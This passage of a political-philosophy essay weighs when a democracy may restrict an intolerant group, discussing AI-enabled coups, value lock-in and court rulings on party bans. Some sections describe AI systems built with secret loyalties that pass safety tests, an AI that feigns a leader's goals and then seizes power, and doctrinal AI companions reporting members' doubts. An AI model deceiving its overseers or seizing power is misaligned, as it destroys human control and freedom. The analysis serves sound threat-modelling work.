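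A society that rejects the second answer can still use taxes, competition law and limits on political spending to keep one group from acquiring nearly everything, as long as these measures apply to everyone and do not single out people who like paperclips. Carlsmith leaves open how much such a society should redistribute, and sets aside why its political order let the group become so dominant. He also thinks that people who care about love and beauty need enough power of their own to keep love and beauty in the world. They may compete for that power by the same lawful means.

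The community of 50,000 differs from the paperclip-makers because its doctrine calls for force where persuasion fails. If a reformed branch gave up force and hoped to end other ways of life only by making converts and buying land, the exception would not cover it, even though its success could leave the country just as uniform. Outsiders might find it hard to tell the two branches apart, because both would trade, preach and obey the law. The unreformed branch would have good reason to do so until it had enough power to use force.

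## What advanced AI changes

Advanced AI could weaken all four assumptions behind the case for leaving the community of 50,000 alone while it obeys the law. These assumptions, drawn variously from Rawls, Popper and Mill, are that power requires many followers, that a group's attitudes have time to soften before it becomes strong, that a country can eventually recover from a takeover, and that outside arguments reach the group's members.

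### Power without followers

Rawls expected freedom to make an intolerant sect more tolerant only if the sect was too weak at the start to impose its will. When he wrote, small sects were almost always weak, because their leaders would have needed help from many people who could refuse.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove that check. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The head of a government or an army could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass safety tests and later act for someone whose control is hidden. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to hack military robots or build weapons in secret. One of these dangers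 can lead to another. A company head whose AI workforce obeys only him could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which could then build it into later ones, including those the army uses.

Such a coup would not require a fully automated army. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. Mature democracies have rarely faced coup attempts because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but robots would have that loyalty only if someone built it in.

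A sect of fifty people could then be too strong for Rawls's prediction to apply. But Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, who already have the necessary access. A farming community lacks that access, but it would become dangerous if a believer or secret sympathiser rose to one of those positions. Police watching its towns would probably miss this. Yet barring all believers from such jobs would repeat Locke's treatment of Catholics, because it would judge individuals by the loyalties other people ascribe to their religion.

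### Strength that grows faster than attitudes change

Rawls's second proviso was that a sect must not grow so fast that loyalty to the constitution has no time to develop. Growth through births and conversions is usually slow enough. Suppose the community would need 5 million members, a tenth of the country, before it could threaten anyone's liberty. Even if it doubled every ten years, which would be very fast for a religion, it would need about 66 years to reach that number, which is 100 times its present size. The moderate Islamists whom Wickham studied changed their views over several decades, so this community would have time for similar changes.

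AI can make a group stronger without increasing its membership. Forethought argues that once AI can do AI research, progress could speed up so much that a single project could do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Building a private army currently takes many people and a long time, so others notice and stop it. AI that could design and manufacture weapons without human workers would make this faster and easier to hide.

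AI might also help intolerant communities soften faster. A member whose cancer responds to a drug that outsiders invented with AI may think better of outsiders. But Rawls expects communities to soften through long experience of fair treatment, and there is little reason to think a whole community could go through that in months.

### Takeovers that nobody can undo

Mill thought that suppressed truths tend to return when the persecutors lose control. This can happen when a dictator dies, his successors quarrel, or soldiers refuse to fire on crowds. Althaus and colleagues point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that internal protest did not bring down the worst regimes of the twentieth century. Recovery has instead depended heavily on the deaths of rulers such as Stalin and Mao, and on foreign invasions like those that removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

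Advanced AI could make an intolerant regime harder to remove. It could help the regime find its opponents before they organise, and police robots would not refuse orders to fire. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI did the work. Althaus and colleagues argue that radical life extension, or running a copy of a ruler's brain on a computer, might let one person rule indefinitely. A regime with much better weapons than its neighbours would not have to fear invasion.

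*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such a regime could use AGI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, if it also had enough power to defend itself against every outside threat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The paper argues that people could store a detailed record of a set of values digitally, with error correction to keep it from changing. AI systems that held those values could run the institutions, and other copies could check them for drift. If people later disagreed about what the values meant, as followers of a religion do after its founders die, they could ask the original AI system, which the institutions could preserve.

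This argument is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can reliably give AI the values they intend. A ruler who was wrong about that might soon lose power to the AI, which would leave his subjects no freer. Forethought notes that an AI that only pretended to share a coup leader's goals could help him take over and then seize power itself.

The possibility of value lock-in means that if neighbours wrongly judge the community of 50,000 harmless, they might be unable to correct the mistake later. It does not make the community any more likely to gain power.

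### Teachers who never doubt the doctrine

Popper wanted to answer intolerant movements with argument first, which requires someone in the movement to listen. The community already runs its own schools, but its teachers are human. Those teachers trade with outsiders, and some probably have doubts that their pupils notice.

Suppose the community trained an AI model on its doctrine and used it to give every child a tutor and every adult a companion. The tutor would answer every standard objection with a reply suited to the pupil. The companion could comfort members who had doubts and report those doubts to the elders. Popper saw it as a warning sign when a movement forbids its followers to listen to argument. This community would not need such a ban, because its members would hear outside arguments mostly in their weakest form.

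Althaus and colleagues worry about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, which has already contributed to delusions in some users. They quote Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, who expects some people to want an AI that will promote their religion and never help them question it. They also speculate that AI could win converts by offering each person a customised version of an extreme ideology. These mechanisms are plausible, but there is still little evidence that AI could keep a whole community's beliefs from changing.

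AI can also help doubters. A sixteen-year-old with a phone can privately ask an outside model about the doctrine, which is easier than letting a missionary into the house. The effect on the community would depend largely on who controlled its children's devices.

Argument, Popper's first resort, would still be useful even if it never reached the community's members, because it can also persuade outsiders, over whom the community's tutors would have no influence, not to join. But refusing to join does little to restrain a group that no longer needs recruits, so this change would matter most in combination with the first change.

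### Fanaticism and mass killing

Some intolerant communities are not fanatical. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each is a matter of degree, and they think the most dangerous movements score highly on all three. The community of 50,000 is certain of its doctrine and would use force, but its members take in elderly neighbours from outside, so they presumably do not regard those neighbours as irredeemably evil.

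Althaus and colleagues measured the harm done by fanaticism by compiling a list of 116 events since 1800 in which intentional mass killing caused more than 100,000 deaths. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of the deaths, and Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of all but two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. They attribute about 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, and less than 3 per cent to democracies. They left out accidental famines and epidemics because they wanted to know what killers intended. They acknowledge that they are not historians, that the death tolls are uncertain, and that many of the classifications are debatable.

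These figures show how many people fanatics have killed, not how likely a fanatic is to kill. Althaus and colleagues estimate that between 500 million and a billion people hold fanatical views, based mostly on surveys about support for violence or for punishments such as death for leaving a religion. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the vast majority of these people have never killed anybody. Almost 80 per cent of the deaths that Althaus and colleagues attribute to fanatics happened under totalitarian regimes. This supports Rawls's view that aims alone are not enough to justify restricting a group. It also explains why Althaus and colleagues are so concerned about AI, which could let a small group do harm that once required control of a state.

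Althaus and colleagues also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One statement was that we should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted the respondents who agreed with this statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. This group made up between 11 and 14 per cent of the analysed respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

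This is a disturbing result, but the figures are rough. The analysis left out about two thirds of the respondents, the online samples were not representative, and many people answered inconsistently. The words may also have meant different things in different languages. People who say in a survey that they want hell to exist might be horrified by a real proposal to create one. Wanting hell to exist was only modestly correlated with the survey's measures of fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. The results are a reason to be careful about who gets unchecked power, but a government cannot use them to decide which communities to fear.

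### Whether fanatics will lose

Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75 per cent of global output, while the three countries they consider clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) produce about 0.5 per cent. Fanatics find it hard to form alliances because they hate one another as well as moderates. They also make mistakes that more open-minded people would avoid. The Nazis' nuclear programme failed partly because they rejected "Jewish physics", and the scientists they drove out helped their enemies. People also tend to leave fanatical societies when they can.

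However, fanatics are more willing to attempt coups, and most fanatics who have ruled a country came to power through a coup or revolution. Fanatics' threats are also more believable, and they often spend heavily on weapons. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its output on its military and nuclear programme. New movements can also grow quickly in unstable times. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, and Althaus and colleagues think the upheaval that AI causes could shorten that interval.

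The disadvantages mostly take effect slowly. A country that drives out its scientists falls behind over years, and a movement that cannot keep allies may still win if it needs them only briefly. So the optimistic forecast depends on how soon advanced AI arrives and who has it first. Althaus and colleagues likewise say that fanaticism's prospects get worse the longer AGI takes.

### When it is safe to wait

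All this suggests a rough test for whether a society can leave an intolerant community alone until it becomes dangerous. Waiting is safe only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time to takeover

The time to takeover runs from when a group starts to acquire the means to take over until nobody can stop it. Detection starts at the same moment and ends when the authorities have the kind of evidence Rawls requires. They must then decide what to do, perhaps in court, and their measures must take effect.

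The table applies this timing condition to the community of 50,000 in three situations. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the condition works.

| | No AI | Downloadable models | A lead over everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 1 year | 2 years | 5 months |
| Time to decide | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Time to respond | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 5 years | 6 years | 4 years 5 months |
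| Time to takeover | 66 years | 33 years | 6 months |
| Safe to wait? | Yes | Yes | No |

Without AI, the community takes 66 years to reach 5 million members if it doubles every decade. To reach that size before a government that needs five years to act, it would have to double about every nine months. Rawls left open how fast a sect must grow before its growth is a danger, and one answer is that it depends on how quickly the society can act.

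**Downloadable models.** The community could get a powerful model today, because anyone can download and run "open-weight" models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best public model had reached 93 days earlier. AI companies may have had private models at that level for longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar gap of about four months, including on tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

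Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so the model needs a small cluster of specialised servers. If every member of the community gave 40 dollars, the community would have 2 million dollars for the servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the model.

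With such a model, the community could write software, plan campaigns, produce large amounts of propaganda, tutor its children and perhaps break into poorly defended computers. The model would run on the community's own servers, where no AI company could monitor its use, so the table allows an extra year for detection. But the model cannot patrol a street or guard a prisoner, and the police and banks can use better models. Even if it helped the community double every five years, a takeover would take about 33 years. A serious cyberattack could happen much sooner, and ordinary criminal law would apply to it.

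These numbers will change as the models improve. If a company builds a model that can do the work of an army, the community might be able to download a similar one a few months later. Its neighbours would already have the model by then, and their safety would depend on how they had used those months.

**A lead over everyone else.** Suppose the community had AI far better than anyone else's and could secretly build weapons within six months. The government would have no chance under normal procedures. Emergency procedures that cut deciding and responding to a month each would still take seven months in all, because the government would not detect the danger for the first five. If it could detect the danger within a month, the same procedures would take three months and succeed.

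The community would find it very hard to build such a lead. Forethought cites an estimate that the data centres for leading AI systems could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody could build one in a farming town unnoticed. The community could more plausibly steal a leading system or gain influence over someone who runs one, which would take far less money and be much harder to detect.

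If the timing condition fails, waiting for visible danger is unsafe, but that alone does not entitle a government to suppress the community. The government may be able to detect trouble sooner or slow a takeover without interfering with anyone's beliefs. Althaus and colleagues favour measures such as controls on AI computing power and better protection against theft. In practice, governments have only ranges of possible times to work with, so they must also decide what chance of acting too late they will accept.

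### Reasons to expect enough time

The third situation may never arise. Forethought accepts that if several countries and companies had similar AI, each could stop the others from taking over. Althaus and colleagues cite forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave a 74 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive in a world with several such powers. Defence may also be easier than attack, in which case a group with a modest lead could not conquer much.

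But these conditions would also protect an intolerant community that had taken over one country. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons deter countries that might otherwise intervene to stop its abuses. A world of well-defended rivals would keep some moral diversity, but the people in the captured country would have lost their freedom and could expect little help.

An AI trained to confirm a doctrine will give worse advice than one trained to find the truth, so dogma could slow a fanatical community down. But the community can exempt the subjects it needs for power from its doctrine. Stalin's Soviet Union built nuclear weapons while enforcing its ideology almost everywhere else. A community with advanced AI could use one model to teach its children and another, without the doctrinal training, to plan.

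Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case that society will have time to adapt. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast this happens will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. In their group's tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

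Overthrowing a government is a very open-ended task, which is a good reason to think a takeover would take longer than benchmark scores suggest. The argument about organisations is strongest when using AI requires their approval. An army that wants robot soldiers must test and buy them, and people can object at every stage. A group that secretly builds its own drones needs no one's approval, although it still needs factories, materials and somewhere to test them.

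Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to become more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm. Two earlier essays from the Knight First Amendment Institute take a similar view. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic interventions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Resilience works well against cyberattacks, since hospitals can restore their computers afterwards. But after a successful takeover, the people who would normally organise the recovery may be in prison. Resilience can still help beforehand, because a country with several independent police forces and backup communications takes longer to seize.

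If organisations change slowly, so do courts, police forces and parliaments. They may take years to adopt the tools for noticing a new kind of threat, while a small group with one leader can adopt the same tools in a week. The slow change that Kapoor and colleagues describe would then lengthen both sides of the timing condition, so a government could not count on it to make waiting safe.

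## How constitutional democracies have limited the exception

Some constitutions already contain a version of the exception. A "militant democracy" is a constitutional order that may restrict parties or groups that aim to abolish it. Courts have had to decide what such a group must want, what it must do, and how likely it must be to succeed before the state may act. They have disagreed most about the required likelihood of success.

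### Loewenstein's case for acting early

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated after the Nazis took power, coined the term "militant democracy". In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for winning power rather than a set of ideas. Fascists kept outwardly to the law, won seats in parliament and used free speech to discredit it, and built private armies that they called bodyguards. Democratic governments allowed this because they felt bound to give every party the same freedoms. Loewenstein thought that governments usually responded too late, and that fear of civil war then paralysed them.

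His main example was the Weimar Republic, which had passed laws against its enemies but enforced them badly. After the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, was murdered in 1922, parliament adopted a law to protect the republic, but Bavaria openly defied it and hostile judges weakened it. The state governments that had to enforce a 1932 ban on political uniforms disagreed about whether they should.

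Loewenstein wanted democracies to pass laws against each part of the fascist technique, such as private armies. He compared their situation to a siege and said they must save themselves "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

Loewenstein considered the objection that governments cannot suppress ideas, since the Social Democrats had survived Germany's ban on socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890. He answered that socialism was an idea, while fascism was only a technique. This is a weak answer, since many fascists believed what they said, and it would not help against the community of 50,000, whose members sincerely believe their doctrine. His own example of Czechoslovakia also counts against him. The country had dissolved its German Nazi party, but Konrad Henlein rebuilt it as a legal party that won more votes than any other in 1935. Loewenstein thought legislation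 was keeping such parties within bounds, but a year after he wrote, Henlein's party helped Hitler break up the country.

Loewenstein said little about who should decide when a siege had begun or ended. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* criticises him for never giving militant democracy a systematic moral justification, and notes that he called its methods "authoritarian democracy". Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that Loewenstein's theory is a form of conservatism that can itself harm democracy. After the war, West Germany adopted militant democracy but let a court decide when to use it.

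### Germany's rule and its first two bans

Under Article 21 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. Only the federal government or either chamber of parliament (the Bundestag or the Bundesrat) may apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court may impose one. Until the court does so, officials may not act against the party's existence, however hostile the party is to that order.

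The court first used this power in 1952 against the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), a successor to the Nazi party. The SRP had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 the court banned the Communist Party (KPD), whose share of the federal vote had fallen from 5.7 per cent in 1949 to 2.2 per cent in 1953.

The KPD was plainly not about to take over West Germany, but the court held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. Hostile beliefs were not enough for a ban, and the party had to have an "actively combative, aggressive attitude" towards the constitutional order. The test therefore covered a party's aims and conduct but not its capacity to achieve those aims.

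Since then, only the case against the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964, has reached a full judgment. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that the first attempt to ban the party failed because the domestic intelligence agencies had informants among its leaders. A court could hardly judge the party's aims fairly if state informants had helped write its statements. The Bundesrat applied again in 2013, after the agencies had withdrawn their informants from the leadership.

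*12 Thesen zum NPD-Urteil* lists five German applications in all. The fifth was against the Free German Workers' Party (FAP).

| Party | Application | Outcome | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRP | November 1951 | Banned, October 1952 | 11 months |
| KPD | November 1951 | Banned, August 1956 | 4 years 9 months |
| FAP | September 1993 | Rejected, November 1994 | 1 year 2 months |
| NPD, first case | January 2001 | Discontinued, March 2003 | 2 years 2 months |
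| NPD, second case | December 2013 | Rejected, January 2017 | 3 years 1 month |

The last figure leaves out the year between the Bundesrat's decision to apply and its application.

### What changed in 2017

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans only, and that it was working systematically towards this goal. The goal violated human dignity because it would have deprived everyone else of nearly all their rights. Under the 1956 standard, the court would probably have banned the party.

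The court unanimously refused to ban the party and expressly abandoned its old rule that a party's prospects of success did not matter. It now requires "specific and weighty indications" that the party could at least possibly succeed. Molier and Rijpkema (2018), in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, call this the "potentiality" criterion. The court considers the party's membership and whether it is growing, along with its money, organisation, election results, allies, seats and methods.

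The NPD did badly on nearly all of these. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), it had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and the parties that did have seats refused to work with it. It had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election. The court found that it dominated the tiny village of Jamel but could not do the same elsewhere. The judges accepted that its supporters sometimes frightened people, and said the police and the criminal courts should deal with this.

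Under the court's test, a party can be too weak to ban, but a takeover doesn't have to be probable. The court reasoned that the framers of the Basic Law had watched the Nazis rise and wanted the state to be able to act early, so making it wait until success was likely would defeat the purpose.

Under this standard, a court could have banned the Nazi party in 1928. The 2017 judgment treats a party's use of force as a weighty sign that it may succeed, and the stormtroopers were already fighting in the streets. A court looking only at election results might have left the party alone, because it won so few votes that May. The length of the case would have been the greater problem, because the NPD's second case took 37 months and the Nazis' electoral breakthrough came only 28 months after the 1928 election.

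The new German standard is closer than the old one to Rawls's security condition, which requires danger to citizens or free institutions, but it is still somewhat looser. The court said that a party might meet the standard by creating an "atmosphere of fear" in a single region, if this was likely to stop people there from taking part freely in politics. If the 300 people who left the community of 50,000 formed a party and terrorised one valley, they could in principle meet the German standard, although Rawls would leave their organisation alone while the country's constitution was secure. In practice, the court might tell the police to arrest the attackers, as it did in the NPD's case.

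The judges also held that the court must dissolve a party that meets the test and cannot choose a milder sanction. They noted that parliament could amend the constitution to allow lesser sanctions, a point that the Bundestag's *Das NPD-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17. Januar 2017* also stresses. Parliament did so within months, and in January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. A party can lose funding for working towards anti-constitutional aims even if it has no chance of achieving them.

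### Groups that are not parties

These protections apply only to political parties. The court rejected the application against the FAP because the group was too weak to count as a party, and a few months later the interior minister banned it as an association. The minister can ban an association without a court's prior approval, though the group may sue afterwards. The grounds for a ban are that the association's aims or activities violate the criminal law or are directed against the constitutional order, whether or not it could succeed.

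Germany stopped exempting religious communities from this law in December 2001. Days later, the government banned the Caliphate State, a small Islamist group based in Cologne. The community of 50,000 is also a religious association, so in Germany its small size would not protect it the way small size protected the NPD. The community might still win in court, because it obeys the law and takes no action against the constitution.

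Acting before a court has reviewed the case saves time but causes errors. In July 2024 Germany's interior minister banned the far-right magazine *Compact* under the law on associations. A court let it resume publication within a month and overturned the ban in June 2025. The magazine survived because it got a quick hearing and its readers were willing to wait. A poor religious community might not recover so easily if its meeting houses were closed for a year.

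### The AfD in late 2026

The NPD clearly had the aim but lacked the capacity. By contrast, few people doubt that Alternative for Germany (AfD) could gain power, since it won about a fifth of the vote in the federal election of February 2025. The legal dispute over the AfD is mostly about the aims of the party as a whole.

On 2 May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency raised the AfD from a "suspected case" to a "confirmed right-wing extremist" organisation. The agency said that the party's ethnic idea of the German people led it to disparage whole groups, especially migrants and Muslims. The AfD sued three days later. On 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne barred the agency from using the higher classification until it decides the main case, according to the court's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung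 einstufen* (2026). Junge Welt's *AfD gewinnt in Eilverfahren um Einstufung als »rechtsextrem«* (2026) reports that the judges were nevertheless sufficiently certain of anti-constitutional efforts within the party. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will im März über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln* (2026) gives 10 March [2027] as the start of the main hearing.

The lower classification still stands, since a higher court dismissed the AfD's appeal against it in a judgment published by Justiz NRW. Some of the party's state branches have the higher classification. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that a court in Lüneburg upheld it for the Lower Saxony branch, again only in urgent proceedings.

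None of these classifications is a ban, and nobody had applied for one by early December 2026. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reported on 2 December that several Social Democratic state interior ministers wanted to examine the possibility. At the time, the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund hoped to become premier of Saxony-Anhalt and the party's first head of a state government. *Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen* (2026) reports that Bremen's interior senator, Eva Högl, wants the Bundesrat to apply for a ban. The Märkische Oderzeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren* (2026) reports that the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, told an interviewer she expects an application in 2027.

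The argument over banning the AfD is largely about timing. In August 2026 at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling for ban proceedings "before it is too late", according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* quotes Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, who warned that a case could last several years and still fail. It also reports a May 2026 poll in which 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one. If the Bundesrat applied in January 2027 and the case took as long as the second case against the NPD, the court would rule in early 2030, about a year after the next regular federal election.

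Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, have proposed narrower proceedings against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, with a focus on four eastern state branches. This would spare members elsewhere who do not share the wing's aims, an advantage if the evidence about the party as a whole is mixed. But it might achieve little if the wing's members joined other branches.

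### Refah and Brandenburg

The leading European case concerned Turkey's Welfare Party, or Refah, which had already been in government. It was the largest party in parliament, and its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, was prime minister from June 1996 to June 1997. Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey* mentions a 1997 poll that projected Refah might win 67 per cent at the next general election. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998, about eight months after the prosecutor applied, and barred Erbakan and several others from party politics for five years.

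Refah complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for Turkey in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). The court held that a party may campaign to change even the constitution, as long as its methods are lawful and democratic and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. It found that Refah's aims were incompatible with those principles, because its leaders had called for Islamic law and for separate legal systems for different religions. Some had also left open the use of force.

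The European judges held that a state may ban a party before it has seized power and begun to carry out its plans, if the danger is already well enough established and imminent. That sounds stricter than Germany's standard of "possible". In the NPD case, the German court argued that the two standards are compatible because the European judges have accepted preventive bans, including bans on small regional parties that approved of terrorism. Some legal scholars dispute that the standards are compatible.

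Refah is a hard case for the claim that courts keep the exception narrow. The party had led a government for a year without introducing Islamic law, although it governed in coalition and the army was watching it closely. ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* notes that three of the seven judges who first heard the case in Strasbourg thought the ban disproportionate. In their dissent, which Lexploria reproduces, they pointed out that Refah was said to be the fifteenth party Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved. The Grand Chamber's 17 judges then upheld the ban unanimously.

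The US Supreme Court has taken a very different approach to speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it heard the appeal of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television crew to a rally. The film showed hooded men, some with guns, around a burning cross, and Brandenburg saying that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing the white race. Ohio sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence. The Court overturned the conviction and set the test that Rawls later adopted, which allows punishment only for inciting lawless action that is both imminent and likely.

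American law had not always been so protective. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders, using the formula about gravity and improbability that Rawls later attacked. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the government did not have to wait until a putsch was about to begin. The European judges said something similar about Refah half a century later.

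| Case | Target | How near the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| KPD (1956) | Party | No prospect of success needed |
| NPD (2017) | Party | Success at least possible |
| Refah (2003) | Party | Established and imminent, but before the party carries out its plans |
| Brandenburg (1969) | Speech | Lawless action imminent and likely |

The American test protects only speech, so it is not directly comparable to the others, though it looks far stricter. A state can still prosecute people who gather weapons and plan an attack. Under *Brandenburg*, the community of 50,000 could preach its doctrine of eventual force indefinitely. Under the German rule, a party with the same doctrine could do so only while it had no chance of success. If it began to grow, its sermons would be evidence against it.

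### Two theories of a self-limiting exception

Courts take their tests from constitutions and earlier cases, and do not always explain why those tests are fair to the people they exclude. In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the political theorist Alexander Kirshner starts from the claim that even opponents of democracy have a right to take part in politics. He argues that the state may restrict them only to protect other people's ability to take part, not to make society more liberal or its politics more pleasant. Those who impose a restriction must also accept that it makes the country less democratic while it lasts. One of his examples is the Democratic Party in the American South after the Civil War, whose supporters used violence and fraud to stop Black citizens from voting.

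Kirshner's theory deals well with that case, because the Democrats were already violating other people's rights. Its implications are less clear for a party that respects everyone's rights until it wins. If the state must wait for a violation, it may have to wait until the party controls the police. If a credible threat is enough, someone still has to decide how credible it must be, which is where the 1956 and 2017 standards differ. Kirshner's emphasis on the harm a ban does is still valuable, because it gives a government a reason to end one.

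In *Militant Democracy* (2018), Bastiaan Rijpkema proposes a different limit. He builds on a 1936 lecture by the Dutch lawyer George van den Bergh, who saw democracy's special strength as its ability to correct itself. Voters can reverse almost any bad decision at a later election, but not a decision to abolish elections. Rijpkema would therefore allow bans only on parties that threaten what self-correction depends on, namely regular elections, competition between parties, and free speech.

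This explains why a democracy may forbid one choice and permit many other bad ones. It also fits the worry about value lock-in, which is that nobody will be able to correct mistakes. But the limit may be too narrow. Under Rijpkema's theory, a democracy could not ban a party that promised to close every mosque but keep free elections and a free press. The German court would count this as an attack on human dignity. Rijpkema can reply that constitutional rights and ordinary judges should protect the mosques, which works as long as the party cannot change the constitution or replace the judges.

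Self-correction can also fail gradually. A government may redraw districts, buy up newspapers and appoint friendly judges without abolishing elections, and no single step makes the government impossible to remove. Ginsburg and Huq (2018) warn in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* that techniques that once protected democracy may not work against such slow decline.

In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman object to militant democracy in general. They argue that whoever decides which groups are democracy's enemies has arbitrary power, because that decision also determines who belongs to the political community. Written tests and independent judges reduce this power but do not remove it, because applying terms such as "possible" and "imminent" still requires a great deal of judgement.

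### How often states use bans, and whether they work

Countries differ widely in how often they ban parties. Germany's court has banned two in 75 years, while Turkey's had dissolved about fifteen by the time it ruled on Refah. Both countries had written constitutions and a court that made the final decision, so these alone do not make bans rare. Germany's procedure is slow, the bodies that can apply for a ban are reluctant to risk losing, and the court now requires evidence that the party could achieve its aims. Turkey's constitution also protected a stricter secularism and the unity of the state, which gave prosecutors more grounds for seeking a ban.

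Bans have had mixed results. The SRP disappeared, but some of its members moved to another far-right party, which later formed the core of the NPD. German communists founded a new party in 1968, and the government did not try to ban it. The law against socialists that Loewenstein mentioned clearly failed. Social Democratic candidates could still stand for election under it, and their share of the vote rose from about 8 per cent in 1878 to about 20 per cent in 1890.

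Refah's members founded a new party, which the Turkish court dissolved in 2001. Some of them, led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then started the more moderate Justice and Development Party. It won the election of November 2002, three months before the European court upheld the ban on Refah. Erdoğan's party dropped the demands that had got its predecessors banned, so the ban arguably worked. But he later weakened the courts and the press, so any moderation was incomplete or did not last. Years of exclusion may also have taught his movement to distrust judges.

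Arenas's findings on Spain's ban on Batasuna may not hold for other parties. Governments choose which parties to ban and probably avoid bans they expect to go badly, so even a long list of successful bans would not show what a ban on a large party would do. The German bans also coincided with rapid economic growth, which may have done more than the bans to make extremism unattractive.

### A group whose capacity appears suddenly

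The 2017 standard works because a party's strength is usually visible. Parties need members and votes, which they rarely gain suddenly. Loewenstein made a similar assumption when he wrote that fascism needed constant publicity and could never develop in the dark.

Suppose the community of 50,000 founded a party in Germany. It has few voters and no allies, and it is not growing, so it would pass almost every part of the court's check as easily as the NPD did. That is the right result today. But those facts would be the same if a few members secretly gained control of AI that could do the work of an army. The judges also consider a party's methods and "all other facts and circumstances", so they could take the AI into account without changing the law, but only if they knew it existed.

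They would also have to decide quickly. The timing condition in the previous section allowed three years for a decision, and the NPD's second case took slightly longer. Even the eight months Turkey took would be too long if a takeover took only six. Urgent proceedings can also be slow. The AfD waited almost ten months for the Cologne court's interim decision.

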